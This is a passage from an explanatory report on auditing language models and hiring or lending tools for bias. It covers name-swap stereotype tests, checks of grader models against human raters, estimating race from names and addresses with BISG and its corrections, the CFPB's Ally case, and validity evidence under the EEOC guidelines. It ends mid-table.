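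net rate = P(stereotyped pair) − P(reversed pair)

In this example the net rate is zero. If women received education answers 60% of the time and men 50%, the two rates would be 0.6 × 0.5 = 30% and 0.4 × 0.5 = 20%, for a net rate of 10%. That equals the difference between 60% and 50%, so the method measures an ordinary gap in rates even though the answers contain no decision. The calculation is the same as the gap (*b* − *c*)/*n* in a paired test of yes-or-no decisions, with the grader deciding which pairs to count.

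### Rates by task and model

In a random sample of chats, the net rate of harmful gender stereotypes was below 0.1% for all six models. The rate was higher for open-ended tasks. It exceeded 2% when GPT-3.5 wrote stories, while the other models stayed below 1% on every task. This difference would not have shown up in an overall average, because most requests, such as arithmetic questions, leave little room for a stereotype.

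For GPT-4o-mini, rates were about twice as high when the chatbot learned the name from a stored memory as when it learned it from the user's profile. Across the 66 tasks, reversed stereotypes were about a tenth as common as stereotyped differences in the same model. If the flagged differences were random, the two would be equally common, so the names probably affected the responses.

Racial stereotypes generally received lower ratings than gender stereotypes. Restaurant recommendations were a notable exception, where a chatbot might suggest an Asian restaurant to a user with an Asian-sounding name. The grader also scored the answers on nine aspects of quality, including accuracy and clarity, and found no statistically significant differences by gender or race. This makes a large quality gap unlikely, but it doesn't establish that quality was equivalent across groups.

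Eloundou and colleagues also compared four models before and after reinforcement learning, the last stage of post-training, on 19 sets of requests chosen partly because they showed bias. Rates of gender stereotypes were roughly 3 to 12 times lower after this stage. Unlike in some of the hiring experiments described earlier, the training seems to have reduced bias without overcorrecting, since the remaining differences still mostly followed the stereotype.

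### Later results from OpenAI

The *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) describes a shorter version of the test, which OpenAI now uses when it releases a model. The user gives a name ("Hi, I'm Ashley"), the model replies, and the user then makes a request such as "Write a fairytale." The test uses more than 600 requests, chosen because GPT-4o-mini's answers to them were often biased. It compares only male and female names.

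OpenAI considers these requests about ten times as difficult as normal use, so it divides the result by ten to estimate the rate in practice. The 2026 system card for GPT-5.5 gives estimated rates of 1.28% for GPT-5.1, 1.00% for GPT-5.2, 0.88% for GPT-5.4 and 1.12% for GPT-5.5. OpenAI concludes that GPT-5.5 performs about as well as its predecessors. With 600 requests and one pair of answers for each, chance alone would move each figure by up to about 0.25 percentage points either way, so there is no clear trend.

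These estimates are about ten times the 2024 figure for random chats, but the increase doesn't show that newer models are more biased. In the new test, the user states the name immediately before the request, whereas the profile version of the 2024 test put it in background text that the model was told to ignore unless relevant. The division by ten is also a rough assumption, because OpenAI chose requests that were difficult for GPT-4o-mini, and a newer model may give stereotyped answers to different ones.

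### Checking the grader

A grading model's ratings need to be checked against human judgement. Eloundou and colleagues asked a diverse group of paid raters to judge pairs of answers to public chat requests. The gender study used 50 pairs. The table compares the raters' average ratings with those of GPT-4o and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. A correlation of 1 would mean perfect agreement, and "same direction" is the share of pairs in which the model and the raters leaned the same way.

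| Stereotypes about | GPT-4o: correlation | GPT-4o: same direction | Llama: correlation | Llama: same direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women and men | 0.86 | 90% | 0.82 | 87% |
| Asian and white people | 0.75 | 68% | 0.77 | 68% |
| Black and white people | 0.67 | 74% | 0.66 | 46% |
| Hispanic and white people | 0.34 | 42% | 0.69 | 58% |

GPT-4o's ratings agreed well with people's for gender stereotypes but poorly for stereotypes about Hispanic people. The low rates of racial stereotyping may therefore partly reflect GPT-4o missing stereotypes that people would notice. Overall, as the researchers concluded, graders from other companies did not agree substantially better with people. But Llama's correlation with human ratings of Hispanic stereotypes was twice as high as GPT-4o's, so a tester could reasonably use different graders for different groups.

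Even the gender result is limited, because the researchers chose the 50 pairs to cover the full range of ratings, whereas nearly every pair in ordinary chats is close to zero. A high correlation across a wide range is only weak evidence that the grader can pick out one harmful pair among a thousand harmless ones. OpenAI also still used GPT-4o to grade GPT-5.5, although people had checked GPT-4o's ratings on answers from much older models.

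Early versions of the grader produced many false positives. When the researchers included labels showing which group received each answer, the grader classified almost any difference as a harmful stereotype. It often classified the same pair that way again after they swapped the labels, which is a contradiction. Hiding the labels reduced the problem.

Hiding them also means that random errors tend to cancel. Suppose a grader wrongly flags 1% of 20,000 harmless pairs, half in each direction on average. The 200 false flags would not change the expected net rate, but they would typically move the measured rate by about 0.07 percentage points (√200/20,000), which is close to the size of the rates OpenAI measured. Systematic errors do not cancel, so if a grader wrongly treats simple language as a harmful stereotype of women, and the chatbot does use slightly simpler language with women, every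 such pair raises the net rate.

A grader may also prefer text that resembles its own. *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (2025) examines this problem in résumé screening by having a model choose the stronger of two résumés. The preference matters less in a name-swap test, because the same chatbot writes both answers. A bigger problem is that the grader may miss a stereotype in the answers because it, like the chatbot, treats the stereotype as normal.

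### Comparing many features

Eloundou and colleagues also searched for differences they hadn't thought of in advance. GPT-4o read small batches of answers and suggested features that might distinguish the two groups, then labelled every pair for each feature. Over 100,000 requests, it judged that the woman's answer used simpler language 52.1% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. In stories, 52.7% of the time it chose the woman's answer as the one that used female pronouns more often for the main character.

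A search like this can easily produce false discoveries, so the researchers used a Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance threshold by the number of features. With 100 features, the threshold for each one drops from 5% to 0.05%.

The correction protects against chance results, but not against a grader that misjudges the feature. GPT-4o's choice of which answer used simpler language matched people's in only 58% of pairs. In one pair, GPT-4o chose the first answer with certainty, while people leaned slightly towards the second. Large samples make this worse, because with 100,000 pairs and no ties, even a split of 50.6% to 49.4% would pass the stricter threshold. The researchers therefore describe these results as a proof of concept. A tester should confirm a difference in any such feature with human readers before calling it a disparity.

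### Names and the framing of résumé summaries

A summary contains no decision either, but a recruiter may rely on it to make one. *Bias in the Tails* tested nearly a million summaries that four models wrote from invented résumés. The résumés carried names associated with eight combinations of race and gender. Each summary had three factual sentences and a fourth that assessed how well the candidate fitted the job. The models had to leave out sensitive details and refer to the candidate as "they". Almost no summary contained the candidate's name, so any effect of the name on a later reader had to come through the summary's wording.

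On average, names made almost no difference. Average summary length varied between groups by less than one word, and positivity by no more than 0.01 on a scale from −1 to 1. The factual sentences were also largely stable. Differences appeared in a minority of the assessments, mainly in how much initiative they attributed to the candidate. For one chief executive job, Llama wrote that a candidate with an Asian woman's name had "the ability to direct staff". When the same résumé had a Black man's name, it wrote "staff management" instead, which a classifier rated as far more active.

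To separate such cases from random variation, the researchers ran each prompt twice with the same name. They called a difference large if it exceeded 95% of the differences between those repeated runs. Large differences were more common between names than between repeated runs in the three open-weight models, but not noticeably more common in GPT-4o-mini. No group consistently did better. In 72% to 88% of the cases where changing the name made a large difference, rerunning the prompt with the same name also made one. Most of the problem is therefore that certain summaries are unstable and can change a lot even when the name stays the same. An employer could find many of these summaries by generating each one twice, without knowing anyone's race or sex.

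### From a summary to an interview

A model's summaries of candidates can create a disparity in interviews only if their wording differs between groups and recruiters respond to the difference. Suppose a model describes 50% of group A's candidates as having led projects, but only 45% of group B's equally qualified candidates. Recruiters interview 30% of the candidates with that description and 20% of the others. The interview rates are then 25% for group A and 24.5% for group B, an impact ratio of 0.98. The 0.5-point gap in interview rates is the 5-point gap in wording multiplied by the wording's effect on the chance of an interview (0.10), so a tester needs to measure both.

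Neither résumé study measured the effect on human recruiters. Keita and colleagues analysed the recommendations without giving them to anyone who had to make a decision. *Bias in the Tails* used two models as judges, which rated each candidate's fit from 1 to 10. The table shows how often the eight versions of a candidate differed by at least two points, and what share of pairs fell on opposite sides of a cutoff of 6:

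| What the judge read | GPT-4o-mini: 2+ points apart | GPT-4o-mini: split by cutoff | Gemma: 2+ points apart | Gemma: split by cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Résumé | 5.4% | 5.6% | 8.1% | 2.9% |
| Assessment sentence only | 14.0% | 8.8% | 20.6% | 10.2% |
| Full summary | 5.9% | 4.4% | 8.3% | 4.4% |

Scores were much less stable when the judge saw only the assessment sentence. Scores based on the full summary, which a recruiter would be more likely to see, were about as stable as those based on the résumé. But in the 10% of cases where the assessments differed most in how much initiative they attributed to the candidate, scores differed by at least two points for 15.2% of full summaries and 7.2% of résumés. So the assessment can still influence a judge who has the facts in the same paragraph.

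When the judges were given the résumés directly, they consistently scored some racial groups higher than others. When GPT-4o-mini was given only the assessment sentence, its scores did not differ significantly between groups. A comparison of outcome rates would therefore reveal no problem, even though individual candidates' scores had become more arbitrary.

Human recruiters might respond more or less strongly than these models. They may check the original résumé, or they may skim the summary and remember only its last sentence. A direct test would take summaries of the same candidate written under different names, remove the names, and randomly assign recruiters to read them. It would then record whom the recruiters chose to interview. As a baseline, the test should include pairs of summaries written under the same name.

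### When no job, loan or home is at stake

American disparate impact law applies to certain kinds of decisions, such as those about jobs, housing and lending. A chatbot that writes a more stereotyped fairy tale for Ashley than for Brian makes no such decision, so the difference would probably not support a claim under that law, even if a tester measured it precisely.

When an employer uses a model's text to choose people, the text becomes part of the selection process. If recruiters select interviewees from machine-written summaries, for example, biased wording could help explain a disparity in interview rates. Like a name effect, though, it couldn't substitute for evidence that the disparity exists.

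Personal advice is harder to classify. Suppose a chatbot suggests that women ask for lower salaries than men, and a user follows the advice and earns less. Her employer didn't choose the chatbot, and the chatbot's developer didn't set her pay, so it is hard to identify an employment practice she could challenge. She would also see only her own answer and couldn't know what a man would have been told. Eloundou and colleagues similarly point out that stereotypes could have an effect across hundreds of millions of users without any one of them noticing.

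For these uses, researchers have proposed voluntary testing and disclosure. *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI* (2025) argues that companies offering AI systems to users should disclose how they personalise answers and test the results for fairness. It says developers of the underlying models should study how their design choices affect fairness and disclose whom they supply. *HALF* (2025) combines results from 12 datasets into a score from 0 to 100 that gives more weight to bias in high-stakes uses. The test data can't determine these weights, because they depend on a moral judgement about how many stereotyped stories are as bad as one lost job.

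## Estimating group membership from names and addresses

A tester can't calculate an impact ratio without knowing which group each applicant belongs to, and many organisations don't have that information. In the United States, the federal Regulation B generally forbids lenders from asking about an applicant's race, colour, religion, national origin or sex. Home mortgages are the main exception, because a separate law requires lenders to record race and ethnicity. Chatbot providers usually don't know their users' race either.

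When group labels are missing, testers estimate them from names and addresses. The standard American method is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which researchers first developed to study disparities in health care. Unlike the names in a name-swap test, which testers put on applications to signal a group, the names used in BISG belong to real people.

### How BISG works

BISG starts with the share of people with a given surname who belong to each group, then adjusts it for where the person lives. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability in light of new evidence, gives:

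P(group | surname, place) ∝ P(group | surname) × P(place | group, surname)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", so the analyst calculates the product for every group and divides each one by the total. The last factor is a problem, because the census doesn't publish where the members of each group with each surname live. BISG therefore assumes that surname and place are independent within each group. For example, it assumes that Black people named Smith are spread across the country in the same way as all other Black people. The formula then needs only published figures:

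P(group | surname, place) ∝ P(group | surname) × P(place | group)

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal agency that enforces lending law, explained how it used BISG in *Using publicly available information to proxy for unidentified race and ethnicity* (2014). Its example is a person named Smith who lives in California:

| Group | Share of all Smiths | Share of the group living in California | Product | BISG probability |
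|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 73.35% | 7.91% | 5.80% | 72.0% |
| Black | 22.22% | 6.03% | 1.34% | 16.6% |
| Hispanic | 1.56% | 27.76% | 0.43% | 5.4% |
| Multiracial | 1.63% | 17.52% | 0.29% | 3.5% |
| Asian or Pacific Islander | 0.40% | 33.35% | 0.13% | 1.7% |
| American Indian or Alaska Native | 0.85% | 7.86% | 0.07% | 0.8% |

The products add up to 8.06%, and dividing the product for Black Americans by this total gives 16.6%. That is lower than the 22.2% for all Smiths, because Black Americans are less likely than members of any other group to live in California.

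In practice, analysts use areas much smaller than states, which can change the estimate greatly. If Smith lived in a neighbourhood with 1,000 Black adults, 200 white adults and nobody else, the probability of being Black would be about 90%. If those two counts were swapped, it would be about 26%.

The independence assumption is only roughly true. Relatives with the same surname often live near one another, and census categories combine people with very different names and histories. In *Estimating Racial Disparities When Race is Not Observed*, McCartan, Fisher and colleagues (2023) give the example of an Asian American named Gupta, who is more likely than other Asian Americans to live in the eastern United States and to have a high income. Even so, they report that BISG's probabilities are usually accurate.

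BIFSG, an extension that adds first names, multiplies each group's product by P(first name | group). It assumes first names are also independent of surname and place within each group. First names are useful when the surname gives little information about group membership, as with Smith. They can also indicate sex, and the CFPB's *Preventing illegal discrimination in auto lending* describes how lenders estimate sex from Social Security records of baby names.

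### Accuracy by group

The CFPB tested BISG on 190,435 mortgage applications for which lenders had recorded race and ethnicity. The first column below shows how often BISG gave a randomly chosen member of a group a higher probability of belonging to it than a randomly chosen non-member. The other two columns, calculated from the CFPB's counts, show the results of counting people as members only when their probability is at least 80%.

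| Group | Member ranked above non-member | Members who reach 80% | Non-members among those who reach 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 94% | 88% | 3% |
| Asian or Pacific Islander | 97% | 73% | 15% |
| Hispanic | 94% | 65% | 13% |
| Black | 95% | 39% | 11% |
| American Indian or Alaska Native | 68% | 0.4% | 5 of 6 people |
| Multiracial | 68% | 0% | 3 of 3 people |

BISG ranks applicants by their likelihood of being Black as well as it ranks them by their likelihood of being Hispanic, but it assigns high probabilities to far fewer Black applicants. Many Black Americans share surnames with white Americans, so mainly those in heavily Black neighbourhoods reach an 80% probability of being Black. An analyst who used this threshold would miss 61% of Black applicants, and the Black applicants identified would not be typical. BISG is close to useless for identifying American Indian and multiracial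 applicants.

The CFPB also had to drop 12% of its original sample, nearly always because the surname wasn't on the Census Bureau's list. The list includes only surnames with at least 100 holders, and *Observing Context Improves Disparity Estimation when Race is Unobserved* (2024) points out that many minority surnames are too rare to qualify.

BISG's errors also vary with income. In *Large Language Models Naively Recover Ethnicity from Individual Records*, Dasanaike (2026) used BISG to assign North Carolina voters to their most likely group. It misclassified about 40% of Black voters in the poorest areas and over 65% in the richest, probably because living in a mostly white area raises a person's estimated probability of being white. *Using Embedding Models to Improve Probabilistic Race Prediction* (2026) attributes much of the income pattern to the generic probabilities that BISG uses when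 a surname is missing from the census list.

This matters for audits because income also affects many of the outcomes testers want to compare. Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026), in *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*, matched North Carolina voters to car insurance premiums in their ZIP codes. They found that using inferred race instead of reported race could make the estimated gaps too small or too large.

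### From probabilities to selection rates

The simplest way to use the probabilities is to assign each person to the likeliest group and compare selection rates as usual. The alternative is to weight each outcome by probability, so that someone with a 70% chance of being Black counts as 0.7 of a Black applicant. The weighted selection rate for group *r* is:

rate for *r* = Σ *pᵢᵣyᵢ* / Σ *pᵢᵣ*

Here *pᵢᵣ* is the probability that applicant *i* belongs to group *r*, and *yᵢ* is 1 if the applicant was selected and 0 otherwise.

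Chen, Kallus and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Under Unawareness*, worked out when each method goes wrong. In their examples, a lender serves two neighbourhoods of 100 people each. The high-income neighbourhood has 70 people from group A and 30 from group B, and the low-income one has 30 from group A and 70 from group B. The analyst knows only where each person lives. The table includes their two lending policies and, in the last row, a variation that favours group A:

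| Lending policy | Approval rates, high-income area | Approval rates, low-income area | True gap | Likeliest group | Weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Considers only income | A 100%, B 100% | A 0%, B 0% | 40 points | 100 points | 40 points |
| Favours B among neighbours | A 70%, B 80% | A 20%, B 30% | 10 points | 46 points | 18.4 points |
| Favours A among neighbours | A 80%, B 70% | A 30%, B 20% | 30 points | 54 points | 21.6 points |

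Assigning people to their most likely group exaggerates the gap in all three cases, because it compares neighbourhoods instead of groups. Weighting gives the correct gap when neighbours from different groups have the same chance of approval. When group A has an advantage among neighbours, weighting understates the gap, because it gives each neighbour the same mixture of group labels and spreads A's advantage over both groups.

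Chen and colleagues proved the general rule. With a large enough sample:

weighted rate − true rate = −E[Cov(membership, outcome | proxy)] / P(group)

The proxy is the information the analyst used to estimate group membership, such as surname and address. The covariance measures whether members of the group get better or worse outcomes than non-members with the same proxy information. The weighted estimate is therefore correct when outcome and true group membership are uncorrelated among people with the same proxy information.

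The direction of the error is harder to predict when the analyst assigns people to groups. Chen and colleagues tested both methods on about 17 million mortgage applications, estimating race from location alone. Assigning applicants with a threshold overstated the approval gaps between white applicants and Black or Hispanic applicants, while weighting understated them. Raising the threshold from 50% to 90% increased the share of applicants the analyst had to leave out from 6.5% to 63%.

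Chasalow, Dasanaike and Imai (2026), in *ℓBISG*, showed that under different conditions, assignment always understates the gap. Their result applies to two groups in a single place, where surname doesn't affect outcomes within a group. If 20% of the people assigned to each group belong to the other, the measured gap is 60% of the true one. The results are compatible because surname errors mix the groups together, whereas address errors can also sort people by wealth.

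### When a language model reads more than the name

Chen and colleagues note that their condition holds automatically if the proxy includes everything the algorithm uses. But a language model that screens job applications uses the whole résumé, while BISG uses only the surname and address. The condition fails if the model's output depends on dialect or life history and these differ between groups even among people with the same surname and neighbourhood.

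The tool described earlier that marks down employment gaps selects 50% of group A and 35% of group B, for an impact ratio of 0.70. Suppose that half the applicants have surnames whose holders are 80% group A and the other half have surnames whose holders are 80% group B. Addresses are unknown, and within each group, employment gaps are equally common whatever the surname. The tool then selects 47% of the applicants with mostly-A surnames and 38% of those with mostly-B surnames. Weighting applicants by these surname probabilities gives estimated selection rates of 45.2% for group A and 39.8% for group B. The estimated impact ratio is 0.88, so a tool that violates the four-fifths rule appears to comply with it.

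Now suppose another tool responds to surnames instead. It selects 50% of applicants with mostly-A surnames and 35% of those with mostly-B surnames, regardless of their actual group. Its true selection rates are 47% for group A and 38% for group B, and weighting gives exactly those rates.

McCartan and colleagues developed a correction for cases like the employment-gap tool. Their method, BIRDiE (Bayesian Instrumental Regression for Disparity Estimation), assumes that surname makes no difference to the outcome among people of the same group in the same place. The selection rate for any surname is then a mixture of the groups' rates:

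rate for a surname = Σ P(group | surname, place) × (rate for that group in that place)

The analyst knows the left-hand side and the probabilities, so only the groups' rates are unknown. Each surname gives another equation, and there are far more surnames than groups. In the employment-gap example, the equations are 47 = 0.8*a* + 0.2*b* and 38 = 0.2*a* + 0.8*b*. Solving them gives the true selection rates, *a* = 50 and *b* = 35.

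The same equations give the wrong answer for the tool that responds to surnames, because it violates BIRDiE's assumption:

| Estimated gap | Tool that penalises employment gaps | Tool that penalises surnames |
|---|---|---|
| True gap | 15 points | 9 points |
| Likeliest group | 9 points | 15 points |
| Weighting | 5.4 points | 9 points |
| BIRDiE's equations | 15 points | 25 points |

The right method therefore depends on what the tool responds to, which a name-swap test can help determine. If changing only the surname rarely changes the output, the corrected estimate is more credible. It could still be wrong, because surnames can also indicate national origin, and people from different countries may have different work histories even if the census puts them in the same group. A tool might also respond to both surnames and employment gaps. In this simple example, if both responses hurt the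 same group, the true gap lies between the weighted and corrected estimates, so both are worth reporting.

### Testing the corrections on known data

North Carolina's voter file lists each voter's race and party, so researchers can compare estimated gaps with true ones. Party choice resembles the employment-gap case, since people who share a surname and neighbourhood may still vote differently depending on their race. In a sample of one million voters, Black voters were 54.6 percentage points more likely than white voters to register as Democrats. McCartan and colleagues estimated this gap at 24.1 points by weighting, 32.5 by assigning each voter to the likeliest group, and 48.5 with their preferred version of BIRDiE.

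*Who Gets Counted?* (Pipal, Wack and Vogel, 2026) found the same pattern in a smaller sample, where the true gap was 52.9 points. Assigning voters to groups understated the gap by 36% to 65%, depending on the classifier, and weighting understated it by 58% to 81%. BIRDiE with ordinary BISG probabilities was off by only 1.2 points.

*Principled Frequentist Estimation of Racial Disparity in Credit Approval under Unobserved Race* (Fisher, Lesnik and Schäfer, 2025) proposes a simpler correction, which uses ordinary regression to estimate approval rates from the probabilities. It also leaves out the address, because where someone lives may affect a loan decision directly, and replaces the national racial mix with one suited to applicants' incomes. In a partly simulated study of Los Angeles mortgages, the typical error in the Black-white impact ratio was 0.106 with weighting and the standard probabilities,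 and 0.022 with these changes. An error of 0.106 could easily move a ratio across the four-fifths threshold.

Corrections can magnify random error. In the two-surname example, the analyst calculates the corrected gap by dividing the difference between the surname groups' selection rates by 0.6, which increases any random error in that difference by two-thirds. If each kind of surname were split 55% to 45% instead of 80% to 20%, the analyst would divide by 0.1, and the error would grow tenfold.

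An analyst who doesn't want to rely on any assumption about surnames can calculate bounds on the disparity instead. Kallus, Mao and Zhou, whose 2022 work Xin and colleagues summarise, showed that proxy information alone generally can't determine a disparity, only a range of possible values. In the employment-gap example, 47 of the 100 applicants with mostly-A surnames passed, but the analyst doesn't know whether those 47 include none, some or all of the 20 group B members with such surnames. The same uncertainty applies to the 20 group A members with mostly-B surnames. The true gap could be anything from 49 points in favour of group A to 31 points in favour of group B.

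That range is too wide to be useful, but more accurate proxies narrow it quickly. If surnames identified the right group 98% of the time, the same tool's gap would have to be between 10.4 and 18.4 points. Bounds are therefore most useful for groups with distinctive names and least useful for comparing Black and white Americans by surname alone.

### The CFPB and the Ally settlement

The best-known use of inferred race in enforcing lending law is the CFPB's 2013 case against the car lender Ally. The agency accused Ally of charging minority borrowers more for loans. Ally's data didn't include race, so the agency inferred it. Ally paid $98 million, including $80 million for borrowers. The CFPB brought several similar cases against other car lenders over the next three years.

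Critics complained that the agency hadn't explained how it identified minority borrowers. The agency responded with its 2014 paper, which included the formula, the software code and the accuracy figures above. Auto Finance News' *CFPB Publishes Methodology For Determining Race* described the paper as a step towards transparency. But as Fisher and colleagues point out, it didn't explain how the agency turned probabilities into estimates of disparity, and the size and direction of any error depend on that step.

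Some critics argued that BISG exaggerated discrimination. Two studies of mortgage data, cited by Xin and colleagues, found larger disparities with inferred race than with reported race. Later evidence is mixed. According to Fisher and colleagues, a study of small business loans by Greenwald and colleagues found an approval gap of 1.4 percentage points with BISG and weighting, and 2.3 points with race estimated from images. These results do not show whether the Ally estimate was too high or too low, because the error in BISG estimates depends on how loan prices varied within and between neighbourhoods.

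Craig (2016), in *The Problems In CFPB Process For Identifying Race*, also objected that when distributing the money, the agency would contact many borrowers who didn't belong to any of the groups it said Ally had harmed. This criticism is hard to answer, because errors that might cancel out in a group average still matter when an agency decides whether to send a particular person a cheque. In the CFPB's mortgage sample, 13% of the people with at least an 80% probability of being Hispanic were not Hispanic, and an 80% cutoff would have excluded 35% of the Hispanic people in the sample. A lower cutoff would include more Hispanic people, but also more people who weren't Hispanic.

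The CFPB's 2026 rule on disparate impact, covered in a later section, changes the legal context for such cases. Insurance regulators in Colorado and New York have considered letting insurers use inferred race to test their own models.

### Application logs and chat logs

BISG is better suited to job and loan applications than to chats, because applicants normally give their real names and often their addresses. But a résumé may list only a city, and BISG is less accurate when the location is less precise. In Pipal and colleagues' sample, which had similar numbers of white, Black and Hispanic voters and fewer Asian voters, BISG assigned 74% to the right group using small census areas, 71% using counties and 64% using surnames alone. Leaving out addresses reduces accuracy most for Black applicants. In the CFPB's mortgage data, the correlation between estimated and reported race fell from 0.70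 to 0.40 for Black applicants when the agency ignored addresses, but only from 0.81 to 0.78 for Hispanic applicants.

BISG's probabilities also depend on how common each group is, which may differ between applicants and the general population. About 14% of American adults were Hispanic in 2010, compared with 5.8% of the applicants in the CFPB's sample. McCartan and colleagues recommend using the racial makeup of the people under study if it is known. A large employer might be able to estimate this from a survey of applicants.

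Chat logs are much harder to use. OpenAI's study of ChatGPT showed that a chatbot often has no name for the user, and that a user who gives a name may give only a first name. Some users invent a name, and if it is on the census list, it will get a probability like any other, with nothing in the output to indicate the mistake. Leaving out everyone without a usable name limits the result to people who chose to give one, and they may ask for different kinds of help than other users.

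Many users also live outside the United States, where American census figures don't apply. Few other countries publish tables of surnames by ethnic group, and the relevant groups may be castes or religious sects instead of races. Chasalow and colleagues designed ℓBISG for such cases. It replaces the surname table with a list of typical names for each group, which a language model can write.

A list alone isn't enough to produce reliable probabilities. For example, a language model included "Lee" in its list of Asian surnames, but most Florida voters named Lee are white or Black. ℓBISG therefore sorts all the names in the data into clusters of similar names, using the lists as a guide, and checks where each cluster is common:

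P(cluster | place) = Σ P(cluster | group) × P(group | place)

Suppose a cluster includes 12% of the people in a town that is 90% group A and 10% group B, and 44% of the people in a town with the reverse mix. The only rates that fit both towns are 8% of group A and 48% of group B. The analyst can then apply Bayes' rule as in ordinary BISG. In tests on American and Lebanese voter records, Chasalow and colleagues got well-calibrated probabilities this way, and in the United States the results were about as accurate as those of BISG. But the method requires people's locations, so it is of little use for a chat log that contains only names. If the local mix of groups is unknown, it also requires lists that don't include names from other groups.

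### Language models as name classifiers

A simpler approach is to ask a language model which group a name suggests. Dasanaike tested this on 10,000 Florida voters, with equal numbers from four racial groups. Google's Gemini 3 Flash was right 83.8% of the time, compared with 68.2% for BISG. Gemini correctly identified 81.7% of Black voters, compared with 48.8% for BISG.

About half of Gemini's lead over BISG came from first names. Gemini was given full names and counties, while BISG used only surnames and counties. Without first names, Gemini's accuracy fell to 76.0%. The results were also weaker in some other places. In Lebanon, for example, Gemini identified 97% of Armenian Orthodox voters from their names, but only 12% of Roman Catholics.

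High accuracy can also be misleading when a model refuses to classify some names. In Pipal and colleagues' test, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 classified only half of the voters, and 89.3% of those classifications were correct. An older tool called pyethnicity, trained on voter files, correctly classified 94.1% of the half it was most confident about.

Haiku was especially likely to answer "Unknown" for older Black voters, so the Black voters it did classify were unusually young. The true difference in average age between white and Black voters was 4.3 years, and Haiku's labels overstated it by 6.0 years. An audit of a hiring tool could go wrong in the same way if the tool treated older and younger applicants differently.

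Better labels don't necessarily lead to better estimates of a gap. When Pipal and colleagues combined language models' answers with BISG, the share of voters classified correctly rose by 3.9 to 5.4 percentage points, but BIRDiE's estimates didn't clearly improve. *Pre-Trained Language Models as Zero-Shot Tools for Social Science Research* (2026) reported more encouraging results. Language models nearly halved the relationship between neighbourhood income and misclassification for Black voters, although they didn't reduce it for Hispanic voters. For outcomes related to where people live, the models' labels gave more accurate estimates of racial gaps than BISG's did.

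Testers should be especially careful about using a model to label the people whose applications it has assessed. If the model treats applicants differently only when it classifies their names as Black, its own labels will pick out exactly those applicants. The test will then measure the gap between people the model classifies as Black and white, which may be larger than the gap between people who are Black and white. Grouping by inferred race likewise produced much larger differences in Tonneau and colleagues' salary test.

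### Privacy

People who leave their race or religion off a form may not want anyone to infer it. The inference can also cause harm if it is wrong, or if someone later uses it for another purpose. For example, a file of users' probable religious sects could be dangerous in a country with sectarian violence, however good the reason for creating it.

Sending people's names to an outside company's language model is another risk. Dasanaike suggests running an open model on the tester's own computers instead. His results show that this can be nearly as accurate in the United States. A small model that he trained on Gemini's labels correctly classified 79.7% of a sample of Florida voters, compared with 83.3% for Gemini.

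A fairness audit also doesn't need to keep anyone's inferred race permanently. An analyst can calculate each person's probabilities, use them to estimate the groups' selection rates and then delete them. Decision-makers should never see these probabilities, and Chen and colleagues note that lenders may not use inferred race in credit decisions.

Where the law allows it, a company could invite a random sample of users to state their race for testing purposes only, and compare their answers with the estimates. Volunteers may differ from other users, but the comparison would at least show whether a method developed for American voters and borrowers works on the company's own users.

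## Searching for a less discriminatory alternative

An employer that finds a disparity in its hiring tool can often change the tool. A less discriminatory alternative must serve the employer's purpose about as well as the original, so a search for one requires measuring each version's disparity and validity, and validity is much harder to measure.

### Evidence that a score is valid

The EEOC's *Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures* (1978) accept three kinds of validity study. A criterion-related study compares scores with a measure of job performance, such as output, error rate, absenteeism or length of service. A content study shows that a test is a representative sample of the work, as a typing test is for a typist. A construct study shows that a test measures some trait, such as attention to detail, and that the trait matters for the job. The Code of Federal Regulations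 (2016) generally calls for criterion-related studies to support the link between the trait and the job, so a construct study usually still requires performance data.

A criterion-related study normally counts only if the relationship between scores and performance is statistically significant at the 5% level. In a large sample, even a very weak relationship can meet this test. With 10,000 employees, a correlation of 0.02 would pass, although the scores would be almost useless for choosing between two applicants. The EEOC sets no minimum correlation, but says it will look closely at a procedure that has a large adverse impact and is supported by a low correlation in a large sample. An employer that ranks applicants may also need stronger evidence than one that uses the same scores only to pass or fail them.

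The performance measure can be biased too. Under the Guidelines, employers should check supervisors' ratings for bias and keep test scores from anyone who rates the employees. Otherwise, a supervisor who knows that the model scored a new recruit highly may give that recruit a higher rating because of the score, which would make the model seem more accurate than it is.

An employer that buys a tool can rely on the vendor's criterion-related study if the study clearly shows validity and covers people who do substantially the same work. The study should also examine fairness for the main groups in the employer's labour market, if such evidence exists. The Guidelines do not accept reputation, promotional literature or testimonials as evidence of validity. By the same logic, a language model's high marks on general benchmarks do not show that its résumé scores predict who will do well in a particular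 warehouse.

According to NT Lakis' *OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines References from Federal Hiring Regulations*, the EEOC's version of the Guidelines remained valid after the federal government's personnel office dropped its references to them on July 31, 2026, although the EEOC plans to rescind them. The article advises private employers not to change how they validate their procedures yet.

### Why most audits cannot measure validity

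Most audits of language models use invented résumés, or real ones with no record of how the applicants later performed, so they can measure a disparity but cannot test whether the score is valid. Some researchers check whether a model selects the résumé with better qualifications, which shows that qualifications affect its choices but not that they predict performance. Others compare the model's choices with those of human recruiters, but a model could do very well on that test by reproducing the recruiters' prejudices.

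Employers have performance records only for people they hired. Laufer and colleagues call this the selective labels problem, and it weakens a validity study even when the score predicts performance. Suppose scores and later performance follow bell curves and have a correlation of 0.32 among all applicants. If the employer hires only the top-scoring fifth, the correlation among those hired is about 0.16, because their scores are fairly similar. An employer would need about 75 employees for an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.32, but about 300 to detect one of 0.16.

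A better design is to score every application without showing anyone the results, hire in the usual way, and compare the scores of the people hired with their performance a year later. The score then doesn't affect who is hired, although the usual method still excludes some applicants. The vendor may also have replaced the model before the year is over. If no validity study is feasible, the Guidelines tell employers to use procedures that are as job related as possible and minimise adverse impact.

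### Many models with the same accuracy

Black, Koepke and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* that reducing a disparity usually doesn't have to make a tool less accurate, because there are almost always many models that predict equally well but make different mistakes. Computer scientists call this model multiplicity.

Suppose two models each screen 100 applicants from group A and 100 from group B. In each group, 50 applicants would do the job well.

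| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
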